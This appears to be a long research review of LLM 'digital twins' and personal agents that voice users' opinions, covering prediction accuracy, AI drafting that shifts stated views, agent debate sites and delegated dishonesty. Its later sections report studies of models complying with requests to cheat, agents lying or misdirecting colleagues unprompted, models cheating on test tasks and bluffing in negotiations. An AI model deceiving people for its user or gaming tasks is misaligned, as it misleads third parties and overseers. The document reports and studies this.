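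Ahn and colleagues then compared the models with a predictor that gives everyone the average of other people's answers. This predictor beat the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that the Twin-2K-500 twins reach about 88% of people's own retest accuracy, similar to the 85% in the interview study. But when Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the average answer scored higher than the twins, at 92.6% compared with 89.0%.

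The comparison somewhat understates the twins' usefulness, because the average requires answers from other people. Nobody has polled a representative sample about Ruth's street, so her agent could not look the average up. To measure what the model contributes without such answers, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on real answers to each new question. The program needed answers from about 180 people to match the correlation that the twins achieved with none. A twin can therefore give a researcher a rough idea of who will like a proposal more, but still be a poor source for what Ruth thinks of it.

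It is less clear whether the personas lack the necessary information or the models fail to use it. In Twin-2K-500, a simple statistical model that used the same personal records, along with other people's answers, explained 15.35% of the deviations, almost three times as much as the language model. The records evidently contain information that the twin doesn't use. But 15.35% is only a quarter of the ceiling, which suggests that even 500 questions about a person leave out most of what determines their next answer.

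### Why some questions are easier

The two analyses of Twin-2K-500 participants seem to conflict on politics. In the 19 new studies, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, but Ahn and colleagues found that the twins did best on policy questions. On ten items about support for a policy, the recovered person-by-item signal amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 other items.

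The most likely explanation is that the studies asked different kinds of political questions. The ten policy items asked directly for support or opposition, and the persona included the person's party and ideology, which help predict those answers. The new studies included less familiar political judgements, such as how people regard someone who donates to both parties, and a party label helps much less in predicting these. The comparison groups also differed. The 29 other items came largely from experiments on judgement and decision-making, for which almost nothing in a persona is relevant, so predictions on the policy items look good by comparison. Even on the policy items, the twins recovered only about a quarter of the person-by-item signal.

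The relevance of the data probably also explains much of the gap between the Columbia result and the 2026 interview study. Park and colleagues' best-informed simulation predicted each General Social Survey answer using the person's interview and their answers to most of the rest of the survey. The Columbia twins had to predict answers on entirely new subjects from personality tests and puzzles. Relevance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the later study also used a stronger model and counted exact matches instead of measuring how far off each answer was.

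Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested relevance more directly by predicting people's answers to a personality questionnaire from different selections of what they had said before. Predictions from the items most closely related to personality were nearly as good as those from the full record, and occasionally better. Predictions from demographics alone were clearly worse.

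Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, can make its predictions vary about as much as real people's answers, but it can also make the model give the wrong person's answer more often. When the Columbia team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. According to Ahn and colleagues, however, the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of variance. In Twin-2K-500, the signal recovered by GPT-4.1-mini fell from 5.67 points to 0.52 after fine-tuning.

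Park and colleagues had more success with an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training it on other participants' answers to the test questions raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. This overlap matters because fine-tuning may not help with new material. In a third dataset, a fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of deviations in the studies it had trained on but only 0.73% in new ones, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77%. Fine-tuning can help with questions that many people have already answered, but these rarely include something as specific as a neighbour's question about a parking plan.

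### Whose answers the models miss

Predictions that stay near the average do the least harm to people who are near it. Zhang and Ma found that, for every task and model they examined, predictions were too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting personality from people's own writing. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default, which can keep the average error low even if the predictions are wrong for everyone at the extremes. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

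The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A user with strong views would therefore get a less accurate twin than a moderate user would, and would probably also mind more when the twin misstated them.

Better information narrows most of these gaps. Park and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups. Across political ideologies, the gap was 7.9 points for twins given demographic facts and 5.2 for twins given interviews and surveys. People's own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points between ideologies, so the remaining gap may reflect how consistently each group answers rather than a fault in the simulation. The education gap fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. Interviews alone widened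 the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points compared with demographic facts.

### Newer models and observed behaviour

The Columbia team mainly tested GPT-4.1, but also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models up to Gemini 3 Pro. None beat GPT-4.1 at its most predictable setting, where the average correlation was 0.232. Ahn and colleagues used two newer, stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to help edit their paper and write code, but did not test either as a twin.

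In tests so far, newer models have predicted individuals about as well as older ones. In the interview study, twins given only the interview reached 0.85 of people's own consistency in 2024 and 0.87 with Claude Opus 5.5, on a slightly different set of questions. Zhang and Ma ran several open models on Twin-2K-500, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, similar to that of the original twins, and for roughly half of the tasks the correlations across people were indistinguishable from those of random answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects in human judgement, compared with 5 to 7 for the others, so models may be getting better at predicting typical human behaviour before they get better at predicting individuals.

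In one of Zhang and Ma's examples, about 45% of people usually refuse a hypothetical vaccine. The twins' refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models for which they give figures. An agent with this tendency would misstate the position of most people who would refuse.

The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may make it worse at predicting what people would do or say. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study by Binz and colleagues that compared models before and after this training. The assistant versions predicted human behaviour less well, and the gap widened over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Products that act for people generally run on assistant models, so a more capable agent won't necessarily predict its user better.

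A more promising approach is to learn from what people do as well as from what they report about themselves. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) started with real conversations between people and AI assistants. One model wrote a description of the user, another used it to imitate that user in a new conversation, and a third compared the imitation with the original and listed the imitation's errors. The first model then revised its description. The average faithfulness score, on a ten-point scale, rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one round and to 6.10 after ten. The team then trained a small model to write such descriptions directly. Its descriptions produced more faithful imitations than those written by GPT-5.5, including on tasks that the original conversation had not covered.

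The judge in these tests was a language model, although the team compared its verdicts with human preferences. The method also captures how someone words requests and reacts to an assistant, which is closer to communication style than to opinion. An agent could learn that Ruth writes short, impatient messages without being able to predict how she will vote on Thursday.

Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to interviews, particularly for predicting choices about money. They point to earlier work in which a model used a record of a person's everyday computer use, collected with consent, to predict later behaviour with well-calibrated confidence. When confidence is well calibrated, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This could help an agent more than a few extra points of accuracy would, because it gives the agent a sound basis for deciding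 when to ask the user.

### From questionnaires to messages

The error rates in these studies do not directly show how often an agent would send false messages. The twin must choose an answer on a questionnaire, whereas an agent can check the calendar, ask its user or leave the question open. Many messages also need no prediction. If Tom asks how wide the desk is, Ruth's agent can look up the width in the listing.

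In other respects, writing a message is harder than filling in a questionnaire. A survey supplies the question and the possible answers, but an agent writing a message has to decide which opinions to mention and what reasons to give, and a single paragraph may contain several claims about the user. Peng and colleagues list negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the attractive uses of digital twins, but their studies only compared survey responses.

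People also adapt what they say to the listener. Ruth might tell an anonymous survey that she opposes the parking plan, tell Tom that she hasn't decided, and say nothing to her landlord. A twin that predicted her survey answer perfectly would still send the wrong message to Tom and her landlord. The Columbia twins did worse on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and they seemed to give that answer more often than the people they modeled.

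Comparing a twin's accuracy with how consistently the person repeats their own answers can also mislead here. If Ruth supports the plan today and opposes it in two weeks, both answers are hers, and she can explain to Tom why she changed her mind. If her agent gets her view wrong, it may give Tom a view she has never held, even if it scores high relative to her own consistency.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. The losses are largest where someone's view on a particular question differs from the usual one, and such views are often the reason for asking. Tom asks about the parking plan because people on the street disagree about it. A note of what Ruth has already said about the plan would probably help her agent more than 500 answers about everything else. Her complaint about finding a space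 doesn't show her view of the plan, because she could have made it whether she supported or opposed the plan.

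## What changes when an agent puts a person's views into words?

Suppose Ruth's agent has a better source for her views than an old complaint. Last week she told it that she is leaning against the parking plan but wants to know how visitor permits would work, and it saved this as a note. Now Tom has asked what she thinks. To answer him, the model has to pick a greeting, decide whether to mention the permits and choose a verb somewhere between "wonder about" and "oppose". These choices can give Tom the wrong idea of Ruth's view even though the note is accurate.

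### From a note to a message

The model works from the note, Tom's question and perhaps a description of how Ruth writes. Wherever these leave something open, it falls back on habits from its training. Here are some replies it might produce from the same note:

| Reply to Tom | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "I'm leaning against it, but I'd like to know about visitor permits first." | Nothing that matters |
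| "Great question! I'm leaning against it, but I'm excited to hear more about the permits!" | Tone: Ruth sounds keener than she is |
| "I'd like to know how visitor permits would work." | Emphasis: her doubts about the plan are gone |
| "I'm against it, because it doesn't provide for visitors." | Position: a leaning has become a decision, and a question has become a complaint |

Developers usually try to get the tone right by storing more about the user. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an email tool that divides a message into parts, such as the greeting and the justification, and saves successful choices of tone as reusable "anchors". If a user found the right mix of warmth and formality for a colleague, the tool can apply it to similar messages later. Someone still has to judge which messages are similar, because the tone that suited a request for a report may be wrong for the same colleague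 after a bereavement.

### A profile from 90 days at work

The most detailed test of this approach is *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. ASPECT is a program that uses someone's messages to work out how they communicate, so that an agent can reply as that person. Twenty employees of one large organisation gave it their meeting transcripts, group messages and direct messages from the previous 90 days. For each of 23 traits, such as humour or talkativeness, a language model searched the material for short exchanges that showed the trait. It then used these examples to fill in a 92-item questionnaire about the employee's communication style, giving each item a rating from 1 to 5 and a reason. A further prompt turned the ratings into a style description for the agent to follow.

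The employees filled in the same questionnaire about themselves at work. ASPECT's ratings differed from the employees' own by an average of 1.39 points per item. That is a large error on a five-point scale, since two whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average. The profiles did better at showing which traits were strong or weak in a given person. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.39 for single items, and higher when the researchers grouped the items into six broad dimensions.

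ASPECT was least accurate on preciseness, which covers how structured, thoughtful and concise someone is. It overrated people by an average of 1.69 points, which was also the average size of its errors, so it rated practically everyone as more precise than they thought they were. Shang and colleagues point out that people edit work messages before sending them, and a program that processes only the edited version will mistake the effects of editing for a personal trait. Other errors came from missing context. The model misclassified one participant's sarcasm as sentimentality and a project manager's talk of risks as personal anxiety. It also credited one person who had hosted meetings with other people's comments.

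Next, the participants went through the traits, comparing the two ratings and reading the evidence. In 141 of 411 reviews they agreed with ASPECT, and in 142 they kept their own rating. In 31 they adopted ASPECT's rating, and in another 42 they settled on something in between, so they changed their own rating in 17.7% of reviews. Some had forgotten how they behaved. One participant had said they rarely made people laugh, but the transcripts showed otherwise. Others decided they had been too hard on themselves or had misunderstood a term. One participant gave themselves a 1 for ingratiation, thinking it meant sycophancy, then moved to a 2 or 3 after seeing that it included ordinary compliments.

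These changes make it hard to say what a true profile would be. ASPECT's errors were measured against the participants' self-ratings, and participants changed some of those ratings after seeing the evidence. Some of the 1.39-point difference must therefore be the participants' own error. But ASPECT had also picked the evidence, and a few well-chosen quotations can persuade people of things about themselves that a fuller record would not support. People also may not want an accurate copy. One participant accepted that the transcripts showed a structured speaker but said this was "not really who I am" and took effort. An agent for work should probably copy the structured style, but an agent that writes to the same person's sister should not.

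To test whether the profiles helped in practice, the researchers wrote ten workplace scenarios with details from each participant's job. Participants rated three replies to each scenario without knowing how each reply was produced, giving 600 ratings in all. The generic reply used no personal information, the self-report reply used the participant's own questionnaire answers, and the profiled reply used ASPECT's ratings along with examples from the participant's messages.

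| Reply | Ranked first | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Profiled | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| Generic | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| Self-report | 25.0% | 2.95 |

If people had ranked the replies at random, each kind would have come first a third of the time, so the advantage is small. The difference between the profiled and generic replies was not statistically significant in the rankings and only just significant in the ratings. Since only the profiled replies drew on real examples, the examples may have helped more than the ratings did. People's own descriptions of their style produced the replies they liked least.

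Four of the 20 participants mostly preferred the generic replies. One of them said a generic reply was like a Halloween mask that isn't shaped to anyone's face, which is fine to wear, while a profiled reply was like a mask moulded wrongly to their own face, which is "deeply uncomfortable". Generic replies also did well when the task was light or the mood unclear, such as planning a team celebration. Participants judged whether a reply sounded like them in an imagined situation, not whether its content was right, and a reply can sound exactly like Ruth while misstating her view of the parking plan.

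### Drafts that people approve

The best evidence on content comes from people who use AI to write about politics. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 2,939 writers. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points and finally as a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model used one of these to write its own paragraph. The writers could edit that paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which version they would use to explain their view to someone.

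Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very lightly, and preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

On scales from 0 to 100, readers who did not know that AI was involved rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry, when they read the AI version of the paragraphs. The AI version also made the writers seem better educated and richer. Most writers told the researchers that they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme, though they had just approved text that did so.

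The AI versions also made people seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. Such a draft therefore tends to misrepresent someone who is uncertain, as Ruth is, more than someone with a firm opinion.

Readers' impressions shifted less when the model rewrote a complete paragraph. Averaged over the 20 scales, the shift was 4.8 points, compared with 10.2 when the model had bullet points and 10.5 when it had only a rating. A personal agent usually works from notes, so its situation is closer to the bullet-point condition. It may shift impressions even more, because the writers had made their bullet points minutes earlier and about the same question.

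Attempts to prevent the shift mostly failed. Warning people about it did not lead them to edit more or to choose the AI text less often. A 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no statistically clear effect. Generating several drafts and using two specially trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's likely stance did work, cutting the added extremeness by 54.6%. But writers then preferred the AI version only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without this step. Röttger and colleagues think this happened because readers' impressions are linked, so a draft that makes the writer look less extreme also makes them look less confident and less clear, and people like to look confident and clear.

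*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because in its experiment AI made people's views look milder. One hundred Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI model however they liked. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. These heavy users also said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as everyone else.

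The second study is much smaller, and its heavy users chose to rely on the model, perhaps because they had no strong view to begin with. The tasks also differed, since the British writers had stated a position before the model wrote anything, whereas the Americans could give it an open question. One plausible explanation is that models sharpen a position they are given and hedge when they are given none. If so, an agent with a note that Ruth is "leaning against" the plan might say that she opposes it, and an agent without a note might say that she sees both sides, which could be just as false.

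Asking for less help does not remove the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments. The models changed the essays more than the students' own revisions had, and all in a similar direction, whereas the students' changes had varied. In examples the researchers examined, the models moved the essays towards support for the cars. One student had written that perhaps the country was not ready because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model asked to correct only the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, nearly reversing the student's meaning.

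Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Personal experience tends to disappear along with the "I", and it may be what matters in a message from a friend. Earlier research had found a similar change in how people write about their cultures. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) mentions Indian authors whose descriptions of their own festivals and foods became more generic or exotic when they wrote with AI, and *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports the general effect described in its title.

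### When the draft changes the writer

A user who reads a draft may also come to agree with it. For the 2023 paper *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions these people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

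Several of the same researchers measured the change more carefully in a larger study, published in March 2026. As Dolan (2026) reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2,582 people wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. The views of those who saw biased suggestions for continuing their sentences moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words, and it was larger than the shift in people who had only read a list of the AI's arguments.

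Warning people about the bias made no difference. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and judged the suggested one, building on it if it seemed acceptable. They felt fully in control because they could delete any suggestion. Topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

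The experiments used deliberately biased assistants, and nobody has shown how long the effect lasts. Approving an agent's draft also differs from writing with an autocomplete tool, but in both cases the user sees a written opinion before forming one. If Ruth is undecided and her agent shows her a reply in favour of the plan, she may approve it and then come to believe it. Her agreement a week later would not prove that the agent had inferred her view correctly. Mor Naaman of Cornell, who worked on several of these studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

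Speech could strengthen the effect. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a virtual-reality prototype that transcribes what a user says, has a model rewrite it and plays the result in a clone of the user's voice. In a planned experiment, the user's avatar will sometimes state the opposite of what the user concluded, and users will then report how much the words felt like their own.

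### Opinions for people who are not there

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents debate questions for absent users, who do none of the writing themselves. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) analysed the site's first 140 debates. An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a free-text memory. From time to time it looks through the open debates, joins those for which its memory seems sufficient and writes a short opinion as the user's view. It also ranks the consensus statements that other agents have proposed and can add one of its own. Users may instead send their agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

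Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a debate were. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Texts with almost the same meaning scored near 1.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without asking the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
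| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote from their memory of their users began with the words "Technical safety governance is", even though almost all of those agents had a substantial memory to draw on. In general, opinions written from longer memories were, if anything, slightly more like the others.

These figures only partly support the inference that agents express the model's own view of a subject in place of the user's, though it fits the drafting experiments. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the people interviewed had chosen the debate themselves. They may hold more distinctive views than most people, or may have picked subjects on which people disagree more. Similarity is also an indirect measure, because two neighbours who agree about parking should get similar opinions from their agents, and opinions that open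 with the same phrase can make different arguments. A direct test would be to show users what their agents wrote and ask them what was wrong, preferably after they had written down their own view.

Users could already see and change what their agents had written, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight ever revised one. Perhaps the other 83 were content, but many may never have looked. When someone did correct an agent's memory, the change applied to future opinions only, so the same mistake stayed in every debate the agent had already joined. The busier the agent, the more old opinions its user has to find and fix. (What would make people check, and make their corrections work, is a question about safeguards.)

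### How small errors can decide a vote

One false message to Tom affects Tom and Ruth. In a collective decision, agents' errors can largely cancel out, or they can add up if they all favour the same side. Suppose a street of 100 households votes on the parking plan through agents, with 48 in favour and 52 against. If every agent has a 20% chance of reporting the wrong side, the expected count is about 49 to 51, and the plan still fails. If the agents instead report all supporters correctly but report 20% of opponents as supporters, the expected count is about 58 to 42, and the plan passes even though no agent is less accurate than before.

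The drafting experiments give some reason to expect errors of the second kind, because models from different companies moved people's texts in the same direction. On Habermolt, letting people bring their own agents did not make the opinions more varied. Low and colleagues warn that misrepresentation could distort a decision while participation appears broad, and that the people affected might never notice.

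Voting rules can also add errors. When an agent on Habermolt proposes a new consensus statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking. Until a participant's agent returns to it, their recorded preference includes a statement that neither of them has considered. Low and colleagues found that this system produced more representative statements than the alternatives they tried. However, language models judged representativeness using the agents' memories and opinions, so they could not detect a memory that was wrong about its user.

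Sometimes an agent departs from its user's opinion by design. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes a delegate, which votes as the person would, from a trustee, which votes in the person's supposed best interests. Acting as a trustee, Ruth's agent might vote for the plan because she complains about finding a space and the plan would free up spaces. That might be good for her, but the council would count the vote as her opinion, and she is leaning against the plan.

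### The case for sending an agent

Still, most people take no part in most decisions that affect them. They lack the time or technical knowledge, and some discussions depend on information that governments and companies will not share. Without an agent, even an imperfect one, many people would say nothing, and their silence would also misrepresent them. An agent can stay in a long discussion and take its turn regardless of its user's status or how nervous they would be.

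The strongest evidence in favour comes from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. They had 746 Americans divide budgets between priorities for AI policy in three ways. In the first, participants themselves joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

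People liked speaking for themselves best and the single AI least. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap between those two on a satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a fairness questionnaire. It closed only a little over half the gap when participants compared the three directly on a ten-point scale, giving 7.6 to speaking for themselves, 6.9 to the agent and 6.1 to the single AI. Participants generally said that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had not said anything they would not have said.

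These results are much more favourable than Habermolt's, probably partly because these agents had just interviewed their users about the topic, while most of Habermolt's worked from general memories. But the British writers also believed that AI text reflected their opinions, and readers still formed a different impression of them. People's approval of their agents shows that they accept being represented in this way, which matters for legitimacy, but it is weak evidence that the agents represented them accurately. The study also does not show how an agent compares with a meeting of neighbours, because the only other speakers in the direct discussions were AI agents.

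Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people to see what gives an agent influence. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or spoke later in each round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and those on Mistral Large had less. These advantages are unrelated to how many people hold a view or how strongly they hold it. Two neighbours with accurate agents could therefore have unequal influence because one chose a different product or told their agent to be stubborn. One participant in the human study complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

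People also have less chance to change their minds when they are absent from a discussion. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is modest, perhaps because everyone in the study completed the whole process in one sitting. A Habermolt user such as Ruth may not know that a debate is taking place, so an argument that would have persuaded her may reach only her agent, which goes on defending the view in its notes.

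## Do people let an agent say what they would not say themselves?

Users would mostly want the errors described so far to be corrected. The false "Yep, I'm here!" in the keyboard sale benefited nobody, but a false statement can also suit the user. If Ruth's agent falsely tells Tom that somebody else has offered £50 for the desk, Tom may pay more than he needed to, and Ruth has little reason to complain. Ruth might have asked for the lie, hinted at it, or known nothing about it.

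### Cheating through a machine

The main evidence on what people ask agents to do comes from 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. They could report a six every time, whatever they had seen. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

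| Method | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose which number the program would report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, partly inflated or fully inflated reports to train the program | About 50% |
| General goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

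The results were nearly the same when participants could choose whether to delegate. The 15% figure is somewhat harsh, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and anyone who moved it a single notch from there was classed as a partial cheater. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

The team next tested plain-language instructions, which is how people usually instruct personal agents. They asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a human and a language model. Based on what participants said they expected the agent to report, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%, perhaps because some participants hinted at cheating without counting it as a request. Participants asked machines to cheat about as often as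 they asked humans.

In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. Here they did ask for slightly more under-reporting from machines than from humans. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

The bigger difference was in how the delegates responded. People asked to cheat fully complied about 40% of the time in the die task and 25% in the tax task, even though they earned more by complying. The language models complied about 95% and 60% of the time in the same tasks. If Ruth told a human assistant to invent a rival buyer, the assistant might well refuse, and these models offered much less of that protection.

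Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse. They used a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They tested each one both in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and at the end of the user's message. The flat ban at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six versions, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating unless the flat ban was at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, the two milder reminders also worked at the end of the user's message, though not for Llama.

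The best safeguard is hard for developers to use, because they must foresee the particular lie and add a ban on it to the request of the person who wants it told. The general reminder, which summarised values published by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, would be much easier to use, but according to Scientific American it had a negligible to moderate effect on cheating.

All four models are now old, and no direct replication with current ones seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence is *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measured cheating on test tasks in 44 model versions. Agents cheated in 64.4% of episodes overall, but the newest models cheated far less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 1.7% of its episodes and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6.1 Sol, cheated in 96.7%. However, these models were breaking rules in their own tasks,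 and a model that has stopped doing so may still mislead other people for its user.

### Distance or extension of the self?

Köbis and colleagues attribute the honesty rates to deniability. Most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, so cheating bothers them even when nobody can catch them. Someone who writes the rule "if I roll a one, report a six" has to face what they are doing, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and avoid thinking about it. Telling a personal agent "Get me the best price you can" could give its user the same deniability.

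Two of the team's results fit this explanation less well. The team had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions left room for deniability, but about half delegated whichever method was offered. They also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern. Deniability is still the most plausible reason for the steep fall in honesty, but the evidence for it comes only from how people behaved.

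Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people acted more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents, although it also describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick those who gave least. Even in the dice and tax experiments, 74% of the people who had both delegated the task and done it themselves said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

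An anonymous draft paper, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, argues that distance is the wrong explanation for closely personalised agents. Its hypothetical example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions, so its trades feel like her own decisions. When the agent starts to exploit less-informed traders, she sees the trades but has no sense that someone else is doing something she should stop. Similarly, if Ruth's agent haggled in her own phrases and exaggerated a little, she might simply recognise herself in the message.

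Both explanations predict that users will let misconduct pass, but they differ on whether users feel responsible for it. To test them, researchers could give some people a generic agent and others an agent trained on their own past choices, then have both agents gradually begin to treat a third party unfairly. Participants would rate how much each action was their own, and the researchers would record when participants stepped in. If distance is the cause, people should feel less like the author of the actions as the agent takes over, and should blame the agent. If the draft is right, users of the personalised agent should keep feeling like the author and step in later than users of the generic one. The draft predicts that this effect will be strongest when the agent proposes an action and the user can veto it, which is how many products handle approval.

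The draft reports no experiment of its own, and the dice programs had no information about their users, so the question is open. The answer matters for design because making users spell out what they want should reduce cheating that depends on deniability, but would help less with a user who reads the exact words and feels they are hers. She may need a prompt to consider how Tom would see them.

### Lies that nobody asked for

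Agents also mislead people without being asked to. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a workplace in which personal agents divided up tasks for four employees. Two of the employees, both data scientists, had told friends in private messages that they would not work with a colleague because he had harassed them, but one of the two had to work with him. Their agents could read these messages and were instructed to keep private matters private, but the users had told them only to "handle" the planning. Another agent kept asking for the real reason whenever someone turned down a task.

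An agent in this position could stay honest by refusing to explain or by giving up the preferred task, but most did neither. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 135 tried to avoid the colleague. Of these, 41 made false claims, for example that their user was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 said only true things but presented a substitute reason as the real one, which the researchers call misdirection. The other 28 did not deceive anyone.

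Stricter confidentiality instructions made the agents more discreet but also less honest. Without such instructions, 71% revealed that their user wanted to avoid the colleague, and 38% avoided deception. Under the strictest instruction, these figures fell to 1% and 21%. In a further test with 100 agents, telling them never to lie for the user made little difference, with 30 making false claims compared with 28 before.

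The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why. In 20 of the 41 cases of false claims, the reasoning described the claim as false before the agent made it. In 18 of those, it then gave reasons to dismiss the doubt, and in 12 it ended by treating the claim as true.

The models ranked differently in these tests than in the cheating tests. Claude Opus 5, which had almost never cheated, made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misdirected in 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated almost every time, made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases. But when Taraz and colleagues gave it a ready-made excuse, a meeting it could easily have moved, it presented the meeting as fixed in 8 of 10 runs.

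The researchers designed this scenario so that honesty would have bad consequences, which makes the rates poor evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office life. Many people would also sympathise with an agent that hid a harassment victim's reasons. But 31 of the 180 agents across all models also promised favours their users had never approved, such as reviewing a colleague's work. Because the user usually gets what she wanted, she has little reason to check what her agent told people.

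### Bluffing and blurting

Haggling gives an agent a more ordinary reason to mislead. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain with each other over groceries in a simulation. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller had a minimum. In some rounds only one side knew both limits, and another model judged that side's honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. One Claude seller, though, stated a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. The main judge rarely found outright lies, but a second judge found them more often, so whether a bluff counts as a lie depends partly on the judge.

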